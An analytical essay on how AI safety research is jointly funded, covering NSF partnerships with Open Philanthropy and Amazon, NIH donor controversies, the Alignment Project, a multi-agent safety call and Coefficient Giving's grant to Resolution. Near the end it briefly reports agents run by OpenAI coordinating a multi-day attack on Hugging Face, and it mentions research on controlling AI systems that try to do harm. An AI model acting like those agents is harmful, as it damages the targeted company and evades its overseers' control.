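Congress lets different agencies accept gifts on different terms. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which provides about a quarter of federal support for basic research at universities, may use donated money only if the donor's sole condition is that it serve the agency's general purposes. So a donor can't legally require NSF to spend a gift on a particular project. In practice, NSF designs a programme that fits its own mission, and the donor helps to pay for it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, can also accept gifts with conditions attached.

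A second route is a co-funding agreement, a version of aligned funding in which the agency chooses the winners for both partners. The agency runs the competition and tells the donor who won, and the agency and the donor sign separate contracts with the winning university.

The third route is a foundation attached to an agency. Congress authorised the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1990 as a charity outside government. It can ask companies for money, which NIH staff are not allowed to do, and it is supposed to keep donors away from the scientists who make the decisions.

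Britain's AISI is not a separate legal body, so a company that gave it money would be giving money to its parent ministry.

### What the donor gains and gives up

A donor that gives through NSF gets reviewers it would struggle to recruit alone. An NSF programme officer usually sends each proposal to three to ten outside experts, and the agency handles about 55,000 proposals a year. NSF also has working grant arrangements with more than 2,000 universities, schools, companies and other organisations, so donors do not have to negotiate a new contract with each university.

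The donor also benefits from the agency's standing. An NSF grant helps a young professor get tenure, while a grant from an unfamiliar foundation may not. This matters for attracting established academics to a new field.

But NSF is slow. It aims to tell applicants the outcome within six months, and that covers only the last stage. It also has less freedom over who can apply. Only American universities and nonprofits could apply to the AI safety programme described below, whereas the Alignment Project accepted applicants from almost anywhere.

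The money may also buy less research. NSF put no special limit on indirect costs in that programme, so universities could charge their usual negotiated rates, which often exceed 50 per cent of a project's direct costs. Private foundations commonly pay 10 to 15 per cent. At a rate of 55 per cent, a $1m grant buys about $645,000 of research. At 15 per cent, it buys about $870,000. (The real gap is smaller, because universities leave some costs, such as large equipment, out of the calculation.)

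### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The main American example in AI safety is a programme that NSF ran with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF planned to spend $20m over two years. Learning-enabled systems, such as self-driving cars or programs that recommend medical treatment, have a machine learning component. The smaller grants went up to $800,000 over three years and the larger ones up to $1.5m over four.

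Open Philanthropy describes a single $5m grant to NSF, which would pass the money on to researchers. If this was the only private money, donors paid a quarter of the total and taxpayers paid the rest.

It is unclear who shaped the text of the call. The call carried the logos of all three partners, but its four contacts were NSF programme directors. A post on the forum LessWrong, *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, described it as the result of "a year of negotiation" and called Open Philanthropy's support essential. Some of the wording resembles the language of people who worry about advanced AI. For example, NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures it wanted to prevent and invited work on reverse-engineering the internal logic of trained models.

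NSF's funding rules may not have fully reflected the donors' concerns. The post claimed that NSF had excluded research that would also make AI much more capable. A commenter pointed out that NSF had excluded only projects that improve safety mainly by improving ordinary measures such as accuracy. A project could be eligible even if it gave developers useful new insights into how to build stronger models.

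After publication, NSF ran the review and made every decision. The donors could observe the process and read proposals, panel summaries and reviews with the reviewers' names removed. They also received information from grantees' annual and final reports. The donors' employees could not take part in a proposal, even by writing a letter of support.

This access was useful to Open Philanthropy, which makes grants in the same field, because it could learn which university teams had good ideas, including teams that NSF turned down, and approach them itself. Whether it did so is not public. It was also not completely disinterested, since Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, but most of the proposals had little to do with Anthropic's products.

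The first round cost $10.9m and funded 11 projects, two more than NSF had expected. NSF announced them in autumn 2023, about five months after the deadline. The donors waited around 20 months from the first talks to the first grants, including a year of negotiation and the three-month application period.

The table groups the projects by the summaries that NSF published. Some of those in the second row could also go in the first.

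| Subject | Number | Lead institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles, power grids and other autonomous systems | 5 | Princeton; Virginia Tech and Berkeley; Illinois and South Carolina; Virginia; Nebraska and Augusta |
| General methods for safe machine learning | 4 | Wisconsin; Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania; Pennsylvania and Berkeley |
| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard; UCLA and Illinois |

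The Virginia team planned to test self-driving software on rare but realistic situations that might make it fail, then improve the software to prevent those failures. The Harvard project was closer to the donors' main worry. It aimed for mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behaviour.

The terms of the call help explain why there were so many robots. NSF required every applicant to define safety precisely for a whole system and explain how the team would check it. An engineer can do this for a drone, for example by defining safety as never hitting the ceiling, but it is much harder for a chatbot. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), written after the programme's researchers met in Philadelphia in February 2025, acknowledges that safety is less well defined for chatbots and depends on context. Most of the programme's investigators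 came from control theory, formal methods (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification) or work on computer-controlled machines.

NSF officials also explained the programme differently from the donors. Open Philanthropy filed its grant under potential risks from advanced AI. Michael Littman, who headed the NSF division involved, told Federal News Network that the problem was how to keep software safe as it adapts to new data, and gave the example of face recognition trained on too many white faces. The descriptions overlap, and $20m could fund useful work under both, but a donor mainly worried about much more powerful systems paid for a portfolio that mostly addressed other problems.

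NSF held the second competition in January 2024, with another $10m planned. Georgia Tech later won $400,000 for work that combines control theory with methods for multi-agent systems. The call covered only those two years, and NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page now lists the programme as archived, with no successor.

By the 2025 workshop, the researchers wanted a broader agenda. The organisers had invited specialists in language models, and one of the four working groups discussed attacks on chatbots and AI agents, although NSF had excluded defence against attackers from the original call. The participants argued that safety is a good subject for publicly funded academics because it is hard to make money from, so industry gives it a lower priority. Coefficient Giving has since run its own call, in 2025, and chosen the projects itself. That call had about $40m, eight times its grant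 to NSF.

### Fairness in AI with Amazon

NSF had already partnered with a company whose products were close to the subject of the research. In 2019 it started a programme on fairness in AI with Amazon. Henry Kautz, an NSF division director, said each partner was expected to contribute about $10m over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021).

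The timing of the launch invited suspicion. Two months earlier, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini had reported that Amazon's face-analysis software got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong about 31 per cent of the time. Amazon disputed their method.

NSF gave Amazon less involvement in selecting proposals than it later gave Open Philanthropy. Under the terms of the 2021 call, NSF gave Amazon only summary figures, such as the number of proposals in each rating category. Amazon could not observe the review or read any proposals. Its staff could join a project only if their main job was elsewhere and they took part in that role.

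| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Fairness in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Private partner | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | Amazon |
| Planned private share | $5m of $20m, if there was no other gift | About $10m of $20m |
| Who chose the projects | NSF | NSF |
| What the partner saw during review | Proposals, anonymous reviews and panel summaries | Summary figures only |
| How the partner paid | Gift to NSF | Its own contract with, or gift to, each team |
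| Reports | NSF shared information from its reports | Amazon could require its own reports and visits |
| Special rights over results | None in the call | Free licence to inventions |

Amazon had more rights after projects were selected. It paid its share of each project under a separate agreement, which it managed "at its own discretion". It could ask grantees for reports, calls and site visits, although NSF told them not to share confidential information. Amazon's researchers could give advice if a grantee asked but could not direct the work.

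The ownership terms also suited a company. Grantees had to give NSF and Amazon a free, worldwide licence to any invention, with the right to pass it on to others. They also had to release their software under permissive open-source licences. NSF ruled out licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a program built on the code to share their own source code. Any company could therefore build the software into a closed product.

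NSF saw this as an advantage, arguing in *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* that companies could apply the results quickly. The last round, in 2022, supported 13 projects, according to Amazon Science, and was worth up to $9.5m, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov.

Critics worried more about industry's influence on research than about Amazon picking the winners. AIwire (2019) reported that NSF's rule on selection had done little to reassure sceptics, who feared that Amazon, Facebook and Google had too much influence over what would count as fair AI. The Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler argued in *Nature* that year that NSF was lending Amazon the legitimacy of its process for a programme worth about 0.03 per cent of the company's annual research budget. He thought this weakened public research as a counterweight to industry.

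Benkler's objection is hard to answer with rules for selecting projects, because the company benefits from the association whichever projects win. The objection applies less to Open Philanthropy, which had no AI product to defend. The best reply is that the projects might not have existed without the partnership, and that a weak project on fairness would have had to pass the same reviewers as any other NSF project.

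Outsiders also could not easily see how much Amazon had added to a grant. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* states that the published budgets include only NSF's part.

### The football league's pledge

Two NIH cases involved much more money and went badly wrong. In 2012, the National Football League (NFL) pledged $30m to the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, mostly for research on brain injuries. The league called the gift unrestricted. Former players were then suing the league over the effects of concussions.

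In 2015, NIH reviewers chose a team led by Robert Stern of Boston University for a seven-year study of chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE), a brain disease linked to repeated blows to the head. Doctors can diagnose it with certainty only after death, and Stern's team wanted to find a way to detect it in living people. The study would cost about $16m. Stern had criticised the National Football League and objected in court to its settlement with the players.

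ESPN reported in December 2015 that the NFL had refused to pay because of Stern, which the league denied. Democratic staff of a House of Representatives committee investigated and concluded in May 2016 that the NFL had improperly tried to influence the selection. League representatives had complained to the NIH that Stern was biased and that the review panel had conflicts of interest. One of the league's medical advisers had been part of a competing application. The NIH examined the complaints, stood by the panel and paid for the whole study with public money.

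Peer review therefore worked, but the separation between donor and agency failed. The attached foundation should have refused to pass on the league's complaints, and the House staff criticised it for not doing its job as an intermediary. The payment terms made this worse, because the league had not handed over all its money in advance and could refuse to pay if it disliked a choice. If the agency had already held the full $30m, it could have signed the grant anyway.

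The Stern study went ahead, but the NIH paid for it with $16m that it could have spent on something else. The partnership ended in 2017 with roughly half of the NFL's pledge unspent.

### The alcohol trial

The second case was a trial of moderate drinking. Researchers planned to randomly assign about 7,800 people to have one drink a day or abstain, and to follow them for around six years to see which group had more heart attacks, strokes and deaths. Five drinks companies, including Anheuser-Busch InBev and Heineken, pledged about $68m of the $100m cost, also through the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health.

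In March 2018, the *New York Times* reported that scientists and officials of the NIH's alcohol institute had courted the companies in 2013 and 2014, before any competition for the grant, and had suggested that the trial might show moderate drinking was healthy. The NIH stopped enrolment in May and asked outside advisers to investigate. In June the NIH's director, Francis Collins, ended the trial, which had enrolled 105 people.

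The advisers found that staff of the alcohol institute had hidden their contacts with industry from colleagues and had steered the competition towards a team led by Kenneth Mukamal of Harvard. They also objected that the trial was big enough to detect a benefit for the heart but too small and too short to detect some harms, particularly cancer. Mukamal's team stood by its protocol.

The failure in this case came much earlier than in the football case. There was a formal call, an application and a scientific review, and the money went through the proper foundation. But the people running the agency's side had broken the rule against soliciting donations. So by the time reviewers saw the proposal, the companies had already heard a promising version of it and the favoured team had a head start, which honest scoring could not have corrected.

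NSF's AI programmes had good rules for the period after each call came out, but those rules did not cover the talks before it. Open Philanthropy and NSF negotiated in private for a year. Negotiating a joint call is normal, and nothing suggests misconduct. An agency could still make such talks more transparent by publishing who proposed the programme and a list of its meetings with donors.

### Political exposure

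Government agencies also change their priorities when governments change. In April 2025, NSF cancelled around 430 grants worth $328m, according to Nextgov's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). Eos reported that NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said the agency would no longer support work it considered out of line with its priorities, including projects on diversity and misinformation. Panchanathan, who in 2023 had praised the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants as evidence of NSF's commitment to AI safety, resigned later in April 2025.

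No cancelled grant is known to have come from either joint programme. Fairness research was more at risk of cancellation than safety research, and Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reported that one of the cancelled projects was about using AI to reduce bias in medical information. But the last Amazon projects had started in 2022 and could run for at most three years, so they were near their end. The safety projects still had a year or more to go.

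They also had little legal protection. The University of Minnesota's *NSF Award Terminations and Statement of Priorities* (2025) traces the cancellations to a termination clause in NSF's general grant conditions. The safety programme's call lists the same conditions for its awards. If NSF had cancelled a safety grant, Open Philanthropy's part of it would have stopped too, because the donors had given their money to NSF. Amazon's separate contracts would have been safer for researchers, because Amazon could still have paid its half of a project if NSF had ended the other half.

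The Trump administration also proposed cutting NSF's 2026 budget by more than half, though Congress kept most of the money. The closest thing to a new safety programme is AI Forge, though it funds work on AI problems that matter to national security. Granted AI (2026), a website that lists grants, reports that NSF and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced it in June 2026. The programme would pay universities $750,000 to $3m for projects of up to a year, and a nonprofit would administer it. The third partner is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was the US AI Safety Institute until the administration renamed it in June 2025.

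In November 2024, governments and charities meeting in San Francisco pledged more than $11m for research on AI-generated media. The American contribution included $3.8m from the US Agency for International Development (USAID) for AI work in its partner countries, including work on this subject. The Trump administration dismantled USAID the next year, so most of that money probably never reached researchers. The other partners kept control of their own money and could continue without USAID's.

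In Britain, the change of mandate had the opposite effect on alignment research. When the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, it also announced that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Five months later AISI launched the Alignment Project, which fitted the new emphasis on security. The institute could then partner with donors concerned about losing control of AI, but no longer with those concerned about bias. AISI still lists an older scheme for research on how society can withstand AI risks, with 20 projects under way, but it has closed to applications. The Alignment Project's second round has not opened either, but the change of name seems unlikely to be the reason.

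Canada changed its tone more than its spending. Its AI safety institute started in November 2024 with C$50m over five years. Evan Solomon became the country's first minister for AI in May 2025 and soon announced that Canada would focus less on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefits. The institute still joined the Alignment Project in July 2025, and remained among its backers in August 2026. CIFAR, a charity, runs the institute's research programme, so a minister who wanted to stop a particular grant would have to go through an organisation he does not manage.

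## Does pooling blunt or sharpen the direction of research?

Funders in a joint fund risk settling on work that none of them objects to, though this happens more slowly than a new minister redirecting a state agency's research, which can take only months. In the invented £10m fund, the company might dislike tests that could embarrass it, the agency might avoid anything that takes ten years, and the foundation might refuse to pay for research that mainly improves the company's products. If each partner can strike out whatever it dislikes, the remaining projects may be decent but excite none of them.

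### Four proposals and three rules

Suppose the three partners score four proposals out of 10, and the fund can pay for two of them.

| Proposal | Foundation | Company | Agency | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a benchmark for dangerous abilities | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7 | 7 |
| B: a new theory of how models acquire goals | 10 | 9 | 1 | 6.7 | 1 | 10 |
| C: a survey of existing safety tests | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.3 | 6 | 7 |
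| D: a way to make the company's chatbot more reliable | 2 | 10 | 3 | 5.0 | 2 | 10 |

If the fund ranks the proposals by average score, it pays for A and B. If it ranks them by lowest score, which is close to giving every partner a veto, it pays for A and C. It then rejects B, a theory that two partners loved, in favor of C, a survey that nobody scored above 7. If it ranks them by highest score, it pays for B and D. The partners and their scores are the same each time, so the cautious choice of C over B comes from the decision rule, not from pooling itself.

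Several other common rules agree with the average. Ranking by the middle score puts B first and A second, as does weighting the scores by the partners' contributions of £5m, £3m and £2m, which gives B 7.9 and A 7. But averages are easy to manipulate. If the agency knew the other scores and raised its own score for C from 7 to 9, C would overtake B, letting the agency block the theory without a formal veto.

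Ranking by highest score gets the theory funded, but it also funds the company's pet project, which the other two partners scored at 2 and 3. A single 10 can reflect foresight or self-interest, and a very low score is just as ambiguous. The agency may have given the theory a 1 because it wants results by March, or because one of its reviewers knows that somebody has already tried the idea and failed, in which case the cautious rule would have prevented a mistake.

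The decision rule matters more as the number of funders grows. Suppose each funder objects to one proposal in five, independently of the others. If every decision must be unanimous, about half of the proposals survive with three funders, but fewer than 3 per cent survive with 16, the number backing the Alignment Project. If one enthusiastic funder is enough to approve a proposal, and each is enthusiastic about one proposal in 20, then 16 funders would support more than half.

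A funder acting alone is not always bolder than a pool. The agency alone would choose A and C, the same pair that results from the veto. If the partners keep their money separate, they may not complete any project. Suppose each has enough for two-thirds of a project. If the foundation backs B, the company backs D and the agency backs A, each project is a third short of its budget.

### Two joint funds with different tastes

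Neither the AISF nor the Alignment Project has published its funders' scores, so the evidence from real funds has to come from their calls for proposals and the grants they made. The natural comparison is Coefficient Giving's 2025 call, in which one funder made all the decisions.

| | AISF's open calls | Alignment Project | Coefficient Giving's 2025 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funders | 8 | 10 at launch, 16 later | 1 |
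| Who set the topics | The Forum's members, then Meridian | AISI's researchers | Its own staff, with technical advisers |
| Favoured | Evaluations and misuse tests | Questions for theorists and for other disciplines | Mostly experiments on language models |
| Discouraged | Work not tied to deployed frontier models | No listed topic within alignment and control | Three areas, including "new moonshots" |
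| Largest usual grant | $500,000 or $600,000 | £1m | $5m |

The AISF best fits the worry that pooled funds favor work every backer can agree on. All eight of its backers have reason to support tests of whether a deployed model can help with a biological or cyber attack. The charities want to prevent catastrophes, and the companies all need such tests and would probably rather share the cost. Most of the fund's 2025 grants paid for some kind of measurement.

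But the Forum's members had settled on evaluations in 2023, before any panel met. Coefficient Giving, acting alone, wanted the same kind of work and ran a separate call on improving evaluations of what models can do alongside its main 2025 call. The mix of funders may better explain the AISF's rule on deployed models than its focus on evaluations. That rule spared the companies' unreleased products from outside tests, but it also had practical advantages.

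Jaan Tallinn helped fund the AISF alongside four AI developers. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists his own priorities as including speed limits on AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. Four competing developers seem very unlikely to agree to fund a campaign for those. Tallinn could put some money into the subjects on which everyone agreed and spend much more on the rest through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A joint fund limited to subjects its members agree on does little harm if they also fund more contentious work separately, but much more if it is researchers' only source of money.

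### An agenda written by one team

AISI's researchers wrote that in designing the Alignment Project agenda they had "deliberately focused on areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". They set two goals, which they called control (preventing AI systems from doing harm even if the systems try to) and alignment (designing systems that do not try to).

UK AISI then divided the work by academic discipline, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, and told researchers to skip to their own field. An economist could start with *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025) without first learning how language models work.

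Many of the alignment questions concerned scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. One method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge decides who is right. Complexity theorists have long studied what a checker with little time can verify about the claims of a much more powerful party. Economists have studied the related problem of how to get honest work from someone who knows more than the person paying. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, had helped develop the idea of debate, so the agenda reflected his team's interests as well as a judgement about which research was neglected.

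There is some support for the claim that funders underrated this kind of work. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest donor in the field, had paid for only about $12m of technical alignment and oversight research in 2024. The Alignment Project started with about $20m. (Open Philanthropy was also Transformer's main funder, and the estimate depends on how Transformer sorted the grants.)

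AISI published the agenda at the launch, when the programme had ten of its 16 backers and just over half of its eventual money. It is not public whether the original backers commented on a draft. Later backers, including OpenAI, had to accept the agenda or not join. Setting the agenda before later funders join protects a programme's direction, because those who dislike the plan stay out instead of weakening it.

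The grants broadly followed the plan. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, Ben Van Roy is building a general mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system. His colleague John Duchi leads a project with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari on what data AI agents need in order to reflect people's honest preferences.

This is limited evidence against the idea that joint funds always drift towards safe subjects. Mathematics is unfashionable in AI safety, but it is also unlikely to offend a backer, which is partly why AISI's team could be bold about method.

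### What the mix of funders explains

Pooling does not seem to push every fund towards the same middle ground. The AISF and the Alignment Project differ from each other at least as much as either differs from Coefficient Giving. The AISF paid for a benchmark on industrial control systems, while the Alignment Project paid Yale and MIT economists to study memory.

Who wrote the agenda explains more of the difference. Coefficient Giving described its 21 areas as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", and AISI said almost the same about its own agenda. In both cases a small group of specialists wrote down what they knew best, regardless of the number of funders.

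Coefficient Giving's call was also less adventurous than one might expect from a single funder. Four of the eight areas it starred as favourites involved attacking models or stress-testing safety methods. It set a high bar for three other areas and advised applicants to avoid them if they had a choice: conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI, new model designs that are easier to understand, and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence". Its two areas of mathematical or theoretical work on predicting models' behaviour overlapped with AISI's interests, but they were a small part of the list.

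The range of applicants also limits how much any funder can influence research. FAR.AI, which won one of the AISF's 11 grants, had over $30m in commitments in 2025 from funders including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). When four funders support the same organisation, the small number of experienced teams probably shapes research more than the funders' voting rules do.

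The mix of funders shows more clearly in where research happens. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the Canadian funder's $1m went to four new Canadian projects within the Alignment Project, at up to $165,000 a year each. These projects may well be excellent, but a strong team in Brazil could not have competed for the money. Earmarking by place narrows the range of applicants a funder can choose from, though it does not push research toward cautious approaches.

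### Five funders agree on one subject

On 11 June 2026, five organisations announced a joint call on a much narrower subject than either of the older funds covered. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) offered up to $10m from Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation (a British nonprofit) and Google's charitable arm, Google.org. The call was for research on what happens when very large numbers of AI agents, built and run by different people, deal with each other. For example, one company's purchasing agent might bargain with another's sales agent while thousands of similar agents react to the same prices.

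Rohin Shah, who directs research on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, argued that agents which follow instructions from other agents create a whole new class of risk, in an article excerpted by The Living Library. The funders divided the work into four areas:

- **Test environments:** realistic simulations, such as virtual marketplaces, in which researchers can study groups of agents safely and repeat each other's experiments.
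- **Agent networks:** how groups develop abilities or weaknesses that no single agent has.
- **Infrastructure:** ways for agents to prove their identity, build a reputation and make binding commitments.
- **Oversight:** methods for detecting collusion, tracing a failure to the agent that caused it, and stopping it.

Most of the five funders were already working on the subject, so they did not have to invent a compromise. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* names three papers that inspired the call, each from a different partner. Google DeepMind had argued that very powerful AI might first appear as a network of weaker systems, ARIA wanted agents to be able to make secure contracts without intermediaries, and the Cooperative AI Foundation had catalogued risks such as collusion and conflict between agents. Schmidt Sciences already had programmes on trustworthy AI and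 on agents. A theme drawn from partners' existing work can be sharper than one they would write from scratch.

The joint call is also more sharply focused than what one of its funders supports alone. Schmidt Sciences runs its own call on the science of trustworthy AI, which has three broad aims, including explaining why models still learn the wrong goals despite today's safety training. The joint call excluded work on the alignment, interpretability and oversight of single agents, purely conceptual work, and simple game-theory models with no credible route to realistic agents. A game theorist who might have applied to the Alignment Project with a question about two AI systems that check each other's answers would probably have had to change her plan for the joint call. If one developer ran both systems, her question would have been outside the call's main concern.

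The exclusion of work on "agentic inequality and power concentration" could matter more. This work concerns what happens if a few people or firms control far more capable agents than everyone else. The funders called it a distinct agenda, which is fair, but Google might also not welcome the findings.

The funders also preferred strengthening the existing systems agents use to communicate over building replacements. Their example was A2A, a protocol Google launched in 2025. They reasoned that widely used systems are hard to displace, which may well be right, but a call written without Google might have put more money into alternatives.

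The funders agreed closely on the theme but kept some freedom in choosing projects. Under the terms in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which are a form of aligned funding, all the funders consider the applications, but a particular funder or group of funders pays for each project and may add its own conditions. If one willing funder is enough, an unusual proposal can succeed despite the others' indifference, as B and D did under the highest-score rule.

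Some of the terms may still favour safer projects. Schmidt Sciences, which manages the call, normally pays for long projects through a series of one-year gifts, and later gifts depend on progress. A researcher with an uncertain idea might therefore promise smaller steps to secure the next gift. Grants run up to $1m, so the money would cover as few as ten projects, or about 33 at $300,000, the limit of the smaller tier. Applications closed on 8 August and awards are due in the autumn, so the funded projects may turn out to be more or less ambitious than the call suggests.

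A narrow theme can also fail to cover later developments. The following month, agents run by OpenAI coordinated a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The funders were mainly interested in agents belonging to many owners, whereas a single developer ran all of these. Research on the attack might still have qualified as work on networks of agents.

### One funder's $160m bet

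Coefficient Giving took almost the opposite approach in July 2026, when it committed $160m to Resolution, a new organisation that was to have no other funder for the moment. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant of $108m, plus a further $52m that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the researchers need. CEPI, by contrast, releases money when a vaccine passes a test. Coefficient Giving can learn that Resolution has hired 60 good people well before anyone knows whether their research works. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

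Resolution's founders hope to employ the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Three of the five areas in their plan, scalable oversight, learning theory and game theory, were already close to the Alignment Project's interests. The other two are heuristic arguments, which are mathematical estimates of a model's behaviour that stop short of proof, and recurring "personas" in how models behave. The founders think any of the five could fail.

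They give three main reasons for putting the areas in one organisation:

1. A gap in one area may be easier to fill from another. Game theorists might prove that a debate between two AI systems is safe once both play perfectly, while learning theorists find that training never gets them there. If separate groups exchange ideas only every six months, and superintelligence is a few years away, they will have time for only a few exchanges.
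2. AI companies may share their newest models only with outsiders who have strong security, which costs too much for most small groups.
3. The founders want AI systems to do much of the research, which requires a lot of computing, and they think one large organisation will find it easier to raise the money.

Resolution's founders argue that safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few bets, most of them purely experimental, and that joining a company would have pulled them in the same direction. They admit that Resolution's research could narrow too. To prevent this, they plan to give a handful of research directors substantial freedom over their teams' direction and hiring, although all the directors will report to Irving.

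One early hire is encouraging. A researcher joining Resolution to work on agent foundations, the theory of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions, wrote in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that delaying the race to superintelligence generally matters more than technical safety work. A consensus committee might not have hired someone who doubted that the work would be useful in time.

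### The same team, two ways of paying

The two routes are unusually easy to compare because Irving and some of his colleagues led both. Their taste in research changed little between July 2025 and July 2026. Under the joint fund, they spread about $36m over 60 projects, mostly by people who kept their university jobs. With Coefficient Giving's money, they could hire full-time colleagues and build shared tools. So the number of funders seems to have affected how the money was spent more than which research it supported.

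Joint funding brought in people whom Resolution is unlikely to employ, such as established economists at Yale and MIT. It also supported many small attempts that could fail without much loss. Resolution offers more money per idea and closer contact between people working on different ones. Its founders acknowledge that it may compete with other organisations for scarce experienced researchers. They do not plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring, so the next generation will need support from elsewhere.

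The case for a single funder is strongest for an idea like B, which most experts might like but one partner would block. Coefficient Giving can also make several large grants based on conflicting views. It recently recommended more than $70m over two years for Redwood Research, which works on controlling models that may already be misaligned, a much more practical approach than Resolution's. One donor can therefore fund a diverse portfolio, as long as its staff want one.

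A donor that decides alone has no other funder's low score to warn it of a mistake. In 2025 Coefficient Giving told applicants to expect a high bar for new moonshots. Fifteen months later, its largest AI safety grant went to an organisation whose aim was close to a moonshot. It may have changed its mind, which would be welcome, or a famous team may have been able to clear the bar. But the advice might have deterred an unknown group with a similar plan from applying in 2025. When one donor provides most of the philanthropic money in a field, its misjudgements leave gaps in the field's research.

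Having more funders helps only if they judge independently. Suppose each of three funders has a one-in-five chance of overlooking a promising subject. If they form their views separately, the chance that all three miss it is under 1 per cent. If they all rely on the same advisers, it stays at 20 per cent, however many funders join. The Alignment Project had 16 backers, but AISI's team alone did the initial screening, so a donor who would have overlooked the same subjects as that team gained no protection by joining.

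Joint funders can also put a large sum into a single approach to building safer AI. In September 2026, the Canadian and German governments together gave C$300m to LawZero, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. That is more than Resolution received. LawZero, which had applied to the Alignment Project a year earlier, will use the money to open an office in Berlin and build computing infrastructure in Canada, so each government can show a benefit at home. The compromise seems to have affected the location of the work more than the science.

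## Does a joint fund add money or only move it?

Adding up what the backers pay into a joint fund gives the amount that passed through it. The amount by which research grew may be much smaller, because some of the money might have reached the same researchers anyway. Additionality is the extent to which a contribution produces spending or research that would not otherwise have happened. It is low when money is fungible, meaning that a gift for one purpose frees the recipient or another funder to spend elsewhere. As a formula:

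*Net addition = contribution − what the contributor would otherwise have spent on the same work − what other funders would otherwise have spent on it*

The last term covers only money that other funders hold back because of the contribution. Both subtracted terms are usually guesses, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the gift. The football league's pledge to the NIH is a rare exception, because the league refused to pay for the brain study and the NIH covered the cost. The league's money would therefore have added nothing to that study, but it would have freed NIH money for other research and so might have increased total funding for medical research. Whether a contribution adds money depends on how broadly one defines "the same work".

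### How one gift can displace another

Economists treat published research as a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they paid for it. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) extended an earlier result by Peter Warr on voluntary giving to such goods. Suppose each donor cares only about the total spent on the good and what it has left for everything else, and takes the other donors' gifts as given. Under the neutrality result, moving money from one donor to another then does not change the total, as long as both gave before and both still give afterwards.

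Suppose a foundation has £7m and a company has £5m, and each can spend its money on alignment research or on its other work. Each judges an outcome by multiplying the amount it keeps for its other work by the total the two spend on research, so it wants a balance of both.

| | Foundation gives | Company gives | Total for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting budgets of £7m and £5m | £3m | £1m | £4m |
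| £500,000 moves from the foundation to the company | £2.5m | £1.5m | £4m |
| £2m moves from the company to the foundation | £4.5m | Nothing | £4.5m |

In the second row the company gives away the whole £500,000 it gained, and the foundation cuts its gift by the same amount. Each donor in effect starts from its own budget plus the other's gift, which is £8m for both donors before and after the transfer. The pattern breaks in the third row because the company stops giving. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) stress in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, their review of the result, that neutrality fails as soon as a transfer changes who contributes.

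The same reasoning applies to a new donor. If a third party gives £1m to the research, the foundation and the company together cut their gifts by £667,000, so the total rises by only £333,000. With 15 existing donors of this kind, the new donor's £1m would add about £63,000.

That is hard to believe of real donors. The theory also implies that as a society grows, the share of people who contribute to a public good shrinks towards zero, which does not fit charities such as the American Red Cross. James Andreoni's *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990) proposed that donors also enjoy the act of giving, a "warm glow", or respond to guilt and social pressure. Such donors care whether a gift is their own or somebody else's, so one gift only partly displaces another. If the company in the example always gives £1m because it wants to be a donor, the newcomer's £1m adds £500,000 instead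 of £333,000. However, Kotchen and Wagner's *Crowding In with Impure Altruism* shows that with warm glow, displacement can be larger or smaller than the older theory predicts.

In theory, donors who decide separately give too little. If the foundation agreed to give £4m and the company £2m, research would get £6m instead of £4m, and both would prefer the result. But once the company had promised its £2m, the foundation would prefer to cut its gift to £2.5m, so the agreement has to be binding. A single pot can bind them, but aligned funding does not. The theoretical case that pooling adds money therefore depends on a binding commitment, which the Alignment Project seems to lack.

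### What experiments on matching gifts found

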